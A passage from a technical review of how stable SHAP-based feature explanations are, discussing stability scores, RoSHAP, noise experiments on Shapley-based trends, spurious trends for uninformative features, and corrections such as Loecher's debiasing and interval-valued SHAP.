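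They trained random forests on seven datasets, repeating the procedure 20 times for each. In every repetition, they drew 50 bootstrap samples of the cases used for the explanation and refitted the linear regression, keeping the forest and the selected features fixed.

| Dataset | Stability score | Average relative deviation | Share of the forest's variance the linear summary explains |
|---|---|---|---|
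| Power plant | 0.988 | 0.012 | 98% |
| California housing | 0.641 | 0.651 | 78% |

These were the highest and lowest stability scores of the seven. A bicycle-sharing dataset scored 0.887 although the linear summary explained only 40% of the variance, so coefficients can be stable even when the fit is poor.

A single feature seems to cause most of the instability in the housing data. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the coefficients of median income, latitude, longitude and house age have individual stability scores between 0.968 and 0.990. Average occupancy, the number of people per household, scores 0.149. It has the second-highest SHAP importance, but its coefficient is −0.028, with a confidence interval from −0.122 to 0.066. Someone who saw only the overall score might distrust the signs of all five coefficients, even though four are stable.

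Outliers are a likely reason for the low housing score, though Kim and colleagues don't test this. In a separate experiment with smaller explanation samples, the power-plant score rose from 0.940 with 100 cases to 0.967 with 300, as expected. The housing score also rose, from 0.771 to 0.812, but it was only 0.641 in the main experiment, which appears to have used more cases. A larger sample is more likely to include one of the few districts with an extreme average occupancy, and the coefficient could then depend heavily on how often a bootstrap sample includes that district.

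Kim and colleagues measured sign accuracy in a different experiment. They kept the features of each dataset but replaced the target with one generated by a known function, then trained a forest on the result. They compared the signs of the coefficients from the explanation sample with those from the full dataset, using the same forest and selected features. Over 30 repetitions, 96.7% of the signs agreed on average for the power-plant features and 74.7% for the housing features. The 95% confidence intervals contained the full-data coefficient 99% of the time for the power plant and 75% for housing.

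These figures measure how well a sample recovers the linear summary of one forest. The reference signs come from that forest, not the known function, so the test doesn't show whether those signs are right about the data. Neither experiment retrained the forest on resampled data while measuring stability. A score of 0.988 means the choice of cases to explain made little difference, but a forest trained on other cases might still have different coefficients.

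### RoSHAP

Xiang and colleagues do retrain the model for every resample. In each run, they add up the absolute SHAP values of a feature over the cases left out of the bootstrap sample. This total, U, is the feature's SHAP importance multiplied by the number of those cases. They then combine the totals from all the runs into one score,

RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) × m²/s,

where P₀ is the share of runs in which U is zero, m is the median of U in the other runs, and s is the standard deviation of U across runs. We can also write m²/s as m × (m/s), the typical size multiplied by a ratio of signal to noise.

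A feature with a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 has a RoSHAP of 500 if it is never zero, but only 200 if the standard deviation is 50. A feature with a median of 40 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 800, so it ranks above both even though it contributes less than half as much to the predictions. A high RoSHAP doesn't necessarily mean high importance. Like SHAP importance, the score has no sign, so an analyst studying the stability of a trend would have to compute r_S or the Shapley slope in each run instead.

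Xiang and colleagues tested the score on simulated data with 600 cases in two classes and 1,000 features. Only ten features, x₁ to x₁₀, carried a signal. Their averages differed between the classes, and the difference shrank from x₁ to x₁₀. The table gives the rank of each signal feature by RoSHAP, after 1,000 and after 10 bootstrap runs of a boosted-tree model, and by SHAP importance from a single run.

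| Feature | 1,000 runs | Share of those runs with U = 0 | 10 runs | Single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0% | 2 | 669 |
| x₂ | 4 | 0% | 3 | 1 |
| x₃ | 2 | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| x₄ | 3 | 0% | 1 | 3 |
| x₅ | 6 | 0.4% | 6 | 12 |
| x₆ | 5 | 0.2% | 5 | 2 |
| x₇ | 9 | 7.2% | 7 | 333 |
| x₈ | 53 | 27.6% | 317 | 387 |
| x₉ | 85 | 37.0% | 95 | 670 |
| x₁₀ | 12 | 11.0% | 10 | 31 |

Eight signal features rank in the top 12 after 10 runs, and eight do after 1,000. Xiang and colleagues write that the single run placed four in the top 12, but their table shows a fifth, x₅, at rank 12.

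The single run may be unusually bad, because it gave no importance to x₁, the strongest signal, which did not happen in any of the 1,000 bootstrap runs. A fairer comparison would use the average number of signal features that a single run finds. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case, placed six signal features in the top 12 without resampling. The simulation supports combining many runs but probably exaggerates the benefit.

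Retraining a model 1,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Xiang and colleagues look for a way to use fewer runs. They prove that U is approximately normally distributed when the number of cases is large, which would let an analyst describe its distribution with a mean and a standard deviation. The proof assumes that a feature's SHAP values for different cases are independent and that no small group of cases dominates the total.

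The independence assumption is hard to accept because all the SHAP values in a run come from the same model. If none of its trees uses a feature, that feature's SHAP value is zero for every case. In the simulation, U was zero for x₉ in 37% of runs. A bootstrap sample of 600 leaves out about 221 cases. If their SHAP values were independent and equally likely to be zero, a 37% chance that all of them are zero would require each to be zero 99.5% of the time, and a typical run would have about one case with a non-zero value. It is much more likely that some models used x₉ for many cases and others didn't use it at all.

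Dependence between cases also increases the variance of their sum. If the absolute SHAP values of 221 cases have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, the variance of U is 12 times what the formula in the theorem gives, and the standard deviation is about 3.5 times as large. Adding more cases doesn't help, because they all depend on the same model.

The RoSHAP score avoids this error because it takes s from the actual spread across runs. But the analyst can no longer rely on the theorem to show that U is close to normal and that a few runs are therefore enough. In the simulation, the totals for x₁ and x₃ were approximately normal and those for x₇ only slightly skewed, which is some evidence that U is close to normal. Even with normal data, however, a standard deviation estimated from 10 runs is typically off by about 24%, and the score divides by this estimate. The score of x₄ was 339 after 1,000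 runs and 780 after 10.

In the leukaemia data, Xiang and colleagues found that a few patients could dominate the variance, which violates the second assumption as well. They therefore could not use the shortcut for this small dataset with thousands of features, where single runs are least reliable. Instead, they used 500 runs and estimated the distributions directly.

Other researchers derive confidence intervals without assuming that SHAP values are independent across cases within a run. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) states that no such method existed for the mean absolute SHAP value, and derives estimates that are approximately normal in large samples. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses cross-fitting to obtain a similar result for a conditional measure of importance. Cross-fitting estimates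 the expected predictions v(S) on one part of the data and applies these estimates to another. Their errors must shrink faster than n^(−1/4) as the sample size n grows, which may be difficult with many correlated features.

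## Do Shapley-based trends hold up better than coefficients under noise?

Gerstorfer and colleagues ran two experiments in which they mixed noise into a dataset and recorded how each measure of trend changed. In both, the Shapley-based trend changed less than the regression coefficient. These results do not establish that the Shapley values caused the difference.

### The two noise experiments

The first experiment used synthetic data with 1,000 cases and 10 features, three of them informative. Gerstorfer and colleagues generated 250 datasets of pure noise and mixed each one into the original data at noise shares from 0.01 to 1, in steps of 0.01. They did this with Gaussian (normally distributed) noise and again with uniform noise. For each mixture, they trained a random forest and a linear model and calculated all the trends, for a total of 25,000 forests per kind of noise.

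In the second experiment, the researchers standardised the fish data, mixed in between 0% and 99% random noise, and repeated this 100 times.

| Data | Most robust | Less robust | Least robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, informative features | Shapley-based trend | Relative traversal rate, then absolute traversal rate | Linear coefficient |
| Fish | Shapley-based trend (r_S and ρ_S) and absolute traversal rate | – | Linear coefficient and relative traversal rate |

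In the fish data, the coefficient and the relative traversal rate became unstable as the features' correlations with length fell, while the other measures stayed relatively unaffected up to much higher noise shares. The relative traversal rate was thus among the least stable measures in this experiment, although it came second in the other. Gerstorfer and colleagues conclude that SHAP values perform "equally well" as the traversal rates, but the Shapley-based trend came first in their synthetic results.

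They give these orders in words and graphs. They don't define robustness or state the noise share at which any measure failed. To conclude from the experiments that Shapley-based trends are more robust than coefficients, we have to assume four things:

1. We can compare a graph of r_S against noise with a graph of a coefficient against noise.
2. The difference comes from the Shapley values and not from the random forest.
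3. A good measure of trend changes little as noise increases.
4. The same thing would happen with other data, other models and other kinds of noise.

### A coefficient and r_S from the same linear model

We can test the first assumption by calculating both measures from one linear model. The derivation below is not a published result.

Suppose a standardised feature has a correlation of 0.5 with a standardised target in 1,000 cases. If we mix noise into the feature with w = 0.9 and leave the target unchanged, the coefficient falls to 0.1/(0.01 + 0.81) ≈ 12% of its original value, by the attenuation formula.

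With interventional SHAP values, r_S for a linear model is 1 if the coefficient is positive and −1 if it is negative, so its average over many noisy datasets is the share of positive coefficients minus the share of negative ones. The signal makes up 1.2% of the noisy feature's variance, so the feature's correlation with the target falls to 0.5 × √0.012 = 0.055. The standard error of a correlation this small is about 1/√1000 = 0.032. The expected correlation is about 1.75 standard errors above zero, so 96% of noisy datasets give a positive coefficient and 4% a negative one. The average r_S is 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92.

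| w | Coefficient, compared with the original | Datasets with a positive coefficient | Average r_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 96% | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 6% | 80% | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 56% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 0.00 |

Because r_S is only the sign of the coefficient, it has the wrong sign in every dataset where the coefficient does. On a graph, r_S would still look far more robust, since at w = 0.9 it has lost 8% of its original value and the coefficient has lost 88%.

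Dividing each average by its standard deviation across datasets doesn't make the comparison fair. This ratio is 2.3 for r_S and 1.75 for the coefficient at w = 0.9, but 0.74 and 0.83 at w = 0.95. The ranking reverses even though the two measures have the same sign as each other in every dataset at both noise shares. A fairer test would count how often each measure has the right sign. Gerstorfer and colleagues could have done this with their 250 noise datasets, but they report only means and confidence intervals.

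Gerstorfer and colleagues don't state whether the target is noisy, which also affects the figures. If we mixed separate noise into the target with the same w of 0.9, the coefficient would fall to 1.2% of its original value, only 58% of datasets would give a positive sign, and the average r_S would be 0.15.

Their r_S came from a forest, so it could take any value between −1 and 1, and its average need not match the table. But like the r_S of a linear model, it doesn't depend on how large the SHAP values are. If noise made all of a feature's SHAP values ten times smaller, the Shapley slope, which is the counterpart of the coefficient, would shrink too, but r_S would stay the same. So we would expect r_S to fall more slowly than a coefficient even if it were no better at finding the direction of a trend.

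In the fish data, noise also acts like a ridge penalty on the coefficient of height, eventually turning it from negative to positive. Some of what Gerstorfer and colleagues call instability may be this systematic change. The forest's trend for height was already positive without noise, so a similar change of sign was not expected.

### Forest or Shapley values?

Gerstorfer and colleagues changed both the model and the measure at once, comparing a linear model with a forest and a measure of size with a measure of direction. The next table separates the two choices, assuming interventional SHAP values.

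| Model | Measure that includes size | Measure of direction only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Coefficient, which equals the Shapley slope | Sign of the coefficient, which equals r_S |
| Random forest | Shapley slope | r_S |

Their experiments compare the linear model's coefficient with the forest's r_S. To tell whether the model or the type of measure makes the difference, we would also need r_S for the linear model and a coefficient-like measure for the forest.

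The traversal rates provide some of the missing evidence because they come from the same forest as the SHAP values. In the fish data, the absolute traversal rate, which counts only the direction of each split, stayed about as stable as r_S. The relative traversal rate, which also uses the size of the differences, became unstable along with the coefficient. So a measure could be stable without Shapley values, but using a forest didn't guarantee it.

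This suggests that ignoring size matters more than the choice of model, but the relative traversal rate may be unstable because of its denominator, which can be close to zero if Gerstorfer and colleagues standardised the fish lengths. The relative rate was also more robust than the absolute one in the synthetic data, whereas we would expect the opposite if ignoring size were the whole explanation.

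#### Changing the model and keeping the explanation method

Caraker and colleagues held either the model or the explanation method fixed in tests with neural networks and 435 pairs of features. They again called a pair unstable if its order of importance reversed more than 10% of the time. When they kept one network and repeated the Kernel SHAP calculation, its random sampling made 47 pairs unstable. This fell to 18 when they used 200 background cases instead of 50 to fill in absent features. Across 20 separately trained networks, 380 pairs were unstable, so most of the instability came from the model. However, they measured the order of importance, and a feature's trend can keep its sign while its rank changes.

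In *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025) changed how they trained a forest but still used Shapley values to explain the result. Their method extracts if-then rules from the forest, combines them with linear terms in a regression, and calculates its Shapley values. When the rules came from an ordinary forest, the estimated effects in one example were erratic, and some values of one feature had a falsely significant effect.

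The researchers removed the false result by training a second forest on artificial outcomes, drawn at random around the first forest's predictions. The rules from the second forest also gave smoother effects. Adding noise during training made the explanation more stable, which the researchers relate to Bishop's work on noise as regularisation. Shapley values did not prevent the false result when the rules came from an ordinary forest.

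There is also a mathematical limit on how stable SHAP values can be. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) derive it in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* from the fact that a case's SHAP values add up to its prediction minus the average prediction. For example, if a model has 10 features and its predictions for two similar patients differ by more than 0.2, at least one feature's SHAP value must differ by more than 0.02 between them, because ten differences of 0.02 or less add up to at most 0.2.

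The same sum applies to two forests trained on different noisy datasets. If their predictions for a case differ greatly, their SHAP values or their average predictions must differ too. The correlation r_S can still be the same for both forests because it doesn't depend on the size of the SHAP values, so a stable r_S doesn't show that the SHAP values are stable.

#### Random feature selection as regularisation

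A forest could also resist noise better than least squares for reasons unrelated to Shapley values. Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, argue that choosing from a random subset of the features at each split works like the penalty in ridge regression. They measured a forest's flexibility by its degrees of freedom,

df = (1/σ²) × Σ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the target for case i, ŷᵢ is the forest's prediction and σ² is the variance of the noise in the target. The number is high if the predictions closely follow the noise in the training data. In four simulated settings, they let the forest choose from 10%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the features at each split. At every tree size, forests with fewer features to choose from had fewer degrees of freedom.

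They then compared the usual random forest, which considers a random third of the features at each split, with bagging, which considers all of them. They varied the ratio of signal variance to noise variance from 0.05 to 6 and repeated each simulation 500 times. Random selection improved predictions most when the signal was weak. The advantage shrank as the signal got stronger, and bagging eventually did better. They saw the same pattern when they added noise to the target in real datasets.

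This makes it plausible that a forest would have an advantage in noisy data however we explained it. But Mentch and Zhou added noise to the target and measured prediction error, while Gerstorfer and colleagues added noise to the features and measured trends.

The comparison with ridge regression is also inexact. Mentch and Zhou showed that it holds for an average of many least-squares regressions, each fitted to a random subset of uncorrelated features. If each regression uses a third of the features, every coefficient shrinks to a third of its original size. In *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search*, Chen, Klusowski and colleagues (2025) studied a procedure that is closer to a decision tree because it picks the best available feature at each step.

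A small example shows the difference. Suppose there are three uncorrelated features and each regression may use only one of them. The algorithm draws some candidates at random and picks the one with the largest coefficient. Averaging over many draws multiplies each feature's coefficient by the probability of picking it:

| Candidates drawn | Strongest feature | Second | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
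| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With one candidate, all the coefficients shrink equally, as they do in ridge regression with uncorrelated features. With two candidates, the amount of shrinkage depends on the feature's rank. Chen, Klusowski and colleagues prove that the degrees of freedom don't always fall as the number of candidates falls, so the analogy with ridge regression fails.

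None of the multipliers is negative, so in this setting random selection can't change the sign of any coefficient or make the sign of r_S more reliable. It could affect signs when features are correlated, because shrinkage then shifts coefficients towards marginal associations, but the proofs cover only uncorrelated features.

It is also possible that Gerstorfer and colleagues' forests didn't use random feature selection at all. They don't state the settings, but they used the default versions of two importance measures from the Python library scikit-learn, so their forests probably came from the same library. According to its documentation page *sklearn.ensemble.RandomForestRegressor*, the default is to consider every feature at each split, which is "equivalent to bagged trees". With that default, the only randomness that matters is in the choice of training cases for each tree.

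Even then, the synthetic data might produce a similar effect. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) studies bagged trees with extra noise features. As more noise features are added, it becomes more likely that one of them looks at least as useful as a given informative feature and replaces it in a split. The paper suggests that this shrinks the informative features' effects much as random selection does. The synthetic data had seven uninformative features that could have displaced informative ones in this way, while all three features in the fish data were informative.

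#### Changing the explanation method and keeping the model

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) compared SHAP with other explanations of the same models. They turned each explanation into a curve for every feature, added the curves together, and tested how well the sum reproduced the model's predictions for new cases. For SHAP, each curve showed the average SHAP value among cases with similar values of the feature.

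The test used 13 real datasets, nine synthetic designs and four types of model. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence when the features were independent, but it did best on real data with dependent features. The test measures how much of the model an explanation captures, not how well the explanation resists noise. Still, it suggests that any advantage of SHAP is likely to depend on how the features are related, even after we remove differences between models.

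### Whether a trend should resist noise

In the single-feature example, the feature explains 25% of the target's variance before we add noise and 0.3% at w = 0.9. At that noise level, a one-unit change in the feature predicts a change in the target only 12% as large as before. For someone who wants to predict the target from the noisy feature, the fall in the coefficient is therefore correct, and a measure that stayed near 1 would be misleading.

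Many analysts want to know only the direction of an effect. Suppose a bicycle-hire company has a bad thermometer and wants to know whether rentals rise with the real temperature. The thermometer's errors make the association look weaker but don't change its direction. A measure that keeps the right sign as the apparent effect shrinks would be useful to the company. Verhoeven and colleagues use r_S only for direction and report the size of an effect separately.

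r_S has a sign, which is a good reason to report it, but a coefficient has one too, so the sign is not a reason to prefer r_S. With one feature, a straight-line relationship and normally distributed data, the sample correlation contains essentially all the information about direction. The coefficient has the same sign as that correlation, so a more complicated measure can't indicate the direction more reliably from the same data.

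The coefficient also comes with a standard error, which an analyst can use to judge how uncertain its direction is. At w = 0.9 in the example, about 42% of noisy datasets would give a coefficient that is significantly positive at the 5% level. Another 54% would give a positive coefficient that is not significant, and 4% a negative one. Almost none would give a significantly negative coefficient. For the same linear model, r_S would be exactly 1 whenever the coefficient is positive and exactly −1 whenever it is negative, even at w = 1, when the feature is pure noise. An analyst with a single dataset therefore could not tell from r_S whether the evidence was strong or weak.

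A forest's r_S can fall as its SHAP values scatter, so it might give some warning. But r_S measures how closely the SHAP values follow a straight line, and a model can learn a nearly straight relationship from noise. Gerstorfer and colleagues found that uninformative features also had large values of r_S, ρ_S and both traversal rates. So a trend that stays large as noise increases does not necessarily show that the forest is still detecting the original signal.

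The trend also has to show the direction the analyst wants to know. Using a model that predicts heart disease, Günther and colleagues plotted the SHAP values of age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients, and the values rose with age. The patient's predicted risk fell when they increased the patient's age in the model and left the other features alone, although the plot seems to mean that it would rise.

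Both results can be correct because the SHAP values of other features may also depend on age. For example, the model might treat chest pain during exercise as a warning sign only at certain ages. Changing the patient's age then also changes the SHAP value of chest pain, which a plot for age alone omits. Günther and colleagues show that the plot matches the change in the prediction if the model is additive, meaning that each feature's effect doesn't depend on the others. In a model with strong interactions, r_S could stay positive at every noise share and still give the wrong direction for a particular patient.

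For fish height, the choice is between marginal and partial association. Independent noise weakens a correlation but does not reverse it in a large sample. Any measure that follows marginal association, including the plain correlation between height and length, will therefore tend to keep its sign. A better test of the forest would count how often r_S still has the right sign at noise shares where the sign of the plain correlation varies between datasets. Gerstorfer and colleagues tracked the correlations as they added noise but don't report this comparison.

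A measure can also be robust because it doesn't depend on the data. For example, a measure that always gave a trend of 1 would never change, however much noise we added. Selbæk and Hammer found a related problem with scores that researchers use to judge explanations. They damaged explanations by known amounts and checked whether each score got worse. Scores for complexity and sparseness, which favor explanations that concentrate on a few features, were better for the damaged explanation than for the intact one.

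### Other data, models and kinds of noise

Gerstorfer and colleagues caution that SHAP results depend on the data supplied as well as on the model, which also limits how far their findings generalise. The noise experiments do not test this dependence, because the software appears to have used the same noisy dataset to train the forest and calculate the SHAP values. An analyst might instead train a model on noisy historical records and explain its predictions for accurately measured new cases. The trend could then behave differently, because a forest's SHAP values can follow different patterns in different parts of a feature's range.

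Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, tested a different kind of noise, reversed class labels. They generated 24 datasets with two features, whose correlation ranged from 0 to 1, and a target with two classes. In half of the datasets, the target depended only on the first feature. In the other half, it followed an exclusive-or rule, so a model needed both features to predict it. They reversed 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels.

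They trained decision trees on these datasets and compared six explanation methods. Three were versions of SHAP. Two others, LIME and a method they call local surrogates, fit a simple model around each case. The last, Tree Interpreter, divides a tree's prediction into a starting average and a contribution from each feature.

Noise lowered the importance of both features under all six methods. LIME and local surrogates were the least affected by noise and by correlation between the features, so they were more robust than the SHAP methods in this study. Tree Interpreter was the most affected by noise. But LIME and local surrogates gave the two features similar importance when only the first mattered, and Ayad and colleagues advise against using either method on data with irrelevant features.

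The study's graphs scale the importances of the two features to add up to one, which causes two problems in measuring the effect of noise. Noise can't lower both scaled importances, so the finding that it lowered both must refer to the values before scaling. Scaling also hides the loss of signal. In one dataset, only the first feature should have mattered, and the features had a correlation of 0.1. Reversing half the labels left nothing to learn, but the decision tree's own importance scores still added up to one, with 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second.

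The second problem is the standard of comparison. Ayad and colleagues calculate the true importance in noisy data by multiplying the original importance by the share of reversed labels. This makes the features twice as important at 50% noise as at 25%. But reversing half the labels at random makes them equivalent to coin tosses, so neither feature has any importance for predicting them. A multiplier of one minus twice the share of reversed labels would give 1, 0.5 and 0 at 0%, 25% and 50% noise. We therefore can't use their figures for noisy data to decide which method was closest to the truth.

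LIME resists noise, but its importance rankings can still change with the random seed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares rankings before and after dividing a numerical feature, age, into a few ranges. For LIME, the median rank correlation between the two was at least 0.986, but it was only 0.944 between two runs on the unchanged data with different seeds. According to the paper, the comparison before and after dividing age used the same seed, so both runs shared the same random samples. An analyst who tested LIME's response to noise with a fixed seed would likewise miss the variation that comes from LIME itself.

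The effect of noise on SHAP can also depend on the design of the model. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) adds noise features to biological measurements and trains neural networks on the result. As the number of noise features increased, the SHAP ranking of the original features agreed less with the ranking from the original data. With an initial layer of 128 units, the SHAP values drifted away from the originals in the network with fixed layer sizes. With a different initial size, the network with fixed layers had more stable SHAP values than the one with adjusted layers. The study measures importance rankings, so it doesn't show whether the signs of the trends changed, but it doesn't support the idea that SHAP explanations resist noise regardless of the model.

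## Why uninformative features can show a strong trend

In the synthetic data, the seven uninformative features also had large values of r_S, ρ_S and both traversal rates. Gerstorfer and colleagues call this interesting but don't explain it. It probably happened because the forest fitted chance patterns in the data, and a correlation doesn't show how small the resulting SHAP values are.

### A large correlation from a tiny effect

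In any finite sample, the average target differs slightly between cases with high and low values of an uninformative feature. If a tree splits on that feature, its predictions include the difference. The following derivation, which is not a published result, shows what happens to r_S.

Suppose a feature X is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model splits it once, at the median. The model predicts m + c above the median and m − c below it. The average prediction is m, so the SHAP values are +c and −c, with a standard deviation of |c|. If c is positive, the product of X and its SHAP value is always c|X|, so

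r_S = c × E|X| / (1 × c) = E|X| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

If c is negative, r_S is −0.80. The size of c cancels, so a difference of one millionth would give the same correlation as a difference of one.

With 1,000 cases and a standardised target, chance alone gives c an average size of about 0.025. For an informative feature that has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, c is about 0.40.

| Measure (absolute value) | Informative feature | Uninformative feature |
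|---|---|---|
| r_S | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ρ_S | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Absolute traversal rate | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP importance | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| Shapley slope | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Regression coefficient | 0.50 | 0.025 |

The first three measures can't distinguish the two features. The relative traversal rate does use the size of the differences, but splits near the bottom of a tree compare groups of only a few cases, whose averages can differ greatly by chance.

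A model with more splits can fit more complicated chance patterns, which lowers r_S, but not to zero. If a model divides an uninformative feature into equal groups and predicts the average target in each, the average size of r_S is 0.80 with two groups, 0.46 with four and 0.27 with ten. A forest averages trees with different thresholds, which smooths the pattern, so its r_S could be higher than we would expect from the ten-group figure.

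### Why 250 trials didn't average the trend away

All 250 noise datasets were mixed into the same 1,000 original cases, so every trial contained the same chance association between a feature and the target. The trend averaged over the trials can therefore be far from zero, even though a chance trend is as likely to be negative as positive.

Suppose an uninformative feature has a correlation of 0.032 with the target in the original cases, which is one standard error above zero. Suppose also that r_S is always 0.80 or −0.80 and has the same sign as the feature's correlation with the target after mixing. If no noise is added to the target, r_S is positive in a share Φ((1 − w)/w) of trials.

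| w | Trials with a positive sign | Average r_S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 84% | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 63% | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 54% | 0.07 |

On a graph, this would look like a strong trend that resists noise. The confidence interval would be narrow too, because it reflects only the variation between noise datasets.

Generating new original cases for every trial would test this explanation. If the explanation is right, the sign would vary from trial to trial, and the average r_S of an uninformative feature would be within about 0.10 of zero in 95% of experiments, at every noise share. If the average stayed large, there would have to be another cause, such as a correlation between the uninformative and informative features created by the process that generated the data, which Gerstorfer and colleagues don't rule out. Even if the average were close to zero,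 an analyst with one dataset would still see a trend of 0.80 or −0.80.

### Inflated SHAP importance

SHAP importance reflects the size of an effect, but it can be too high for uninformative features. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, simulated 120 cases with a yes-or-no target and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Even when none of the features was related to the target, those with many distinct values got higher SHAP importance. A tree has more places to split such features, so it has more chances to find a split that seems useful.

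*A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) reports a simulation in which the problem gets worse for SHAP as trees get deeper. It also proves a related result for impurity importance, which adds up how much a feature's splits reduce the variation in the target. The bound on that measure's expected bias is inversely proportional to the minimum number of cases in a leaf.

Loecher also trained a forest on age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID to predict who survived the Titanic. The ID is only a row number, but its SHAP values were widely spread, which gave it high importance. The spread barely changed when Loecher shuffled the IDs. For passenger 42, the ID made the second-largest contribution to the prediction.

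As Loecher points out, the forest does use the passenger ID, so the ID's SHAP values are misleading only if we take them as evidence about who survived.

### Shrinking SHAP values that don't replicate

Loecher's correction checks whether a second model gives similar SHAP values:

1. Split the data in two and train a separate forest on each part.
2. Compute SHAP values for the cases in one part with both forests. The forest trained on those cases gives the in-sample values, and the other gives the out-of-sample values.
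3. For each feature, regress the out-of-sample values on the in-sample values.
4. Multiply the in-sample values by the slope of this regression.

In a simulation with 240 cases, the in-sample SHAP values explained 91% of the variance in the out-of-sample values for the one informative feature, and 5% or less for the other four. The correction therefore left the informative feature's values almost unchanged and shrank the others towards zero. An analyst can avoid training two forests by comparing, within one forest, the trees that used a case in training with those that didn't. The SHAP values from the trees that didn't use the case are called out-of-bag values.

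This correction helps with importance but not with r_S. Multiplying all of a feature's SHAP values by a positive slope does not change r_S, and multiplying them by a negative slope only reverses its sign. The correction also relies on the two forests fitting chance patterns of different shapes. In the median-split example, both models have a single step at the median. If the second model's step is c′, the slope is c′/c and the corrected values are +c′ and −c′, which are no smaller on average than the original values. But c and c′ have opposite signs half the time, so comparing r_S between the two models can show that a trend is due to chance.

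### Interval-valued SHAP

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, instead ask how much a SHAP value could change if the training data had included a few more cases. They keep the splits fixed and add s imaginary cases whose class is unknown. If a leaf has N cases, of which n are in the class of interest, adding m cases gives its predicted probability the range

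n/(N + m) to (n + m)/(N + m).

If two cases are added to a leaf where 3 of 5 cases are in the class, the proportion in the class can range from 0.43 to 0.71, but for a leaf with 300 of 500 it ranges only from 0.598 to 0.602. A SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf values, so it has a range too. The pessimistic version puts the added cases in whichever leaves widen this range most. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, the size of the contribution was between 0.133 and 0.141 for blood glucose and between 0.122 and 0.135 for body mass index. These ranges overlap, so it is uncertain which feature contributed more.

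To reduce the importance of uninformative features, Zhu and colleagues average the smallest absolute value in each case's range. They compared this pessimistic score with Loecher's correction in a simulation Loecher had also used. The simulation has 2,000 cases and 50 features with 2 to 51 distinct values, and five of the first ten features are informative. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen informative feature scores higher than a randomly chosen uninformative one. Ranking features at random would give 0.5.

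| Score | Loecher, 100 repetitions | Zhu and colleagues, 5 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP importance | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Out-of-bag SHAP importance | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Shrunken SHAP importance | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Pessimistic SHAP importance | – | 0.83 |

Loecher's large improvement did not appear in the second study, where shrinking made the ranking slightly worse. Leaf size may explain this. Loecher grew trees down to single cases, while Zhu and colleagues' general procedure was to choose a minimum leaf size of 5, 10 or 20. If they did the same here, their ordinary SHAP values would have had less bias to correct. The order of their four scores is also uncertain, because each comes from only five repetitions and has a standard error of roughly 0.05.

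The intervals can fail to flag chance patterns in large leaves. Suppose a median split of 1,000 cases puts 258 positive cases in one half and 242 in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The SHAP value is 0.016, and adding two cases gives a range of about 0.015 to 0.017, which seems to rule out zero. But the standard error of the SHAP value over new datasets is also 0.016. Zhu and colleagues say that their score measures stability and doesn't test whether a pattern holds in new data.

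### Reporting importance and using held-out data

The simplest safeguard is to report SHAP importance beside the trend. In the median-split example, both trends are 0.80, but the importances are 0.40 and 0.025, so an analyst could see which trend to take seriously. Choosing a cutoff is harder because importance can itself be inflated.

Kim and colleagues' confidence intervals for their coefficients don't solve this problem, because they describe the fitted model. If the model consists only of a chance split, regressing 1,000 of its predictions on the feature gives a standardised coefficient of 0.80 that is 42 standard errors from zero. In their simulation, the method gave a clear direction to features without one only 7% of the time, but it was explaining a known function, not a trained model, so there were no chance patterns to find.

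Another common safeguard is to compute SHAP values on cases the model wasn't trained on. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) does this because values computed on training data overstate the importance of features the model has memorised. Held-out cases helped in both simulations above, but Loecher found that out-of-bag values were not enough to fix the passenger ID problem.

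New cases don't help in the median-split example, because they also get SHAP values of +c or −c, so r_S is still 0.80. The SHAP calculation doesn't use the target, so it can't show that the pattern is missing from the new data. An analyst has to use the new targets, for example by checking whether they are higher on average for cases above the median, or by training a second model on the new data.

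### Shuffling the target

Shuffling the target breaks its connection with every feature but keeps the correlations between features. An analyst can retrain the model on many shuffled datasets to see what results chance alone would produce. *Detection of independent associations in a large epidemiologic dataset* uses 999 shuffles and calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffled datasets with a higher score) / (1 + number of shuffles).

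The lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.001. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* also describes a shortcut by Altmann and colleagues. Because retraining is slow, they use fewer shuffles and fit a normal distribution or another standard curve to the scores.

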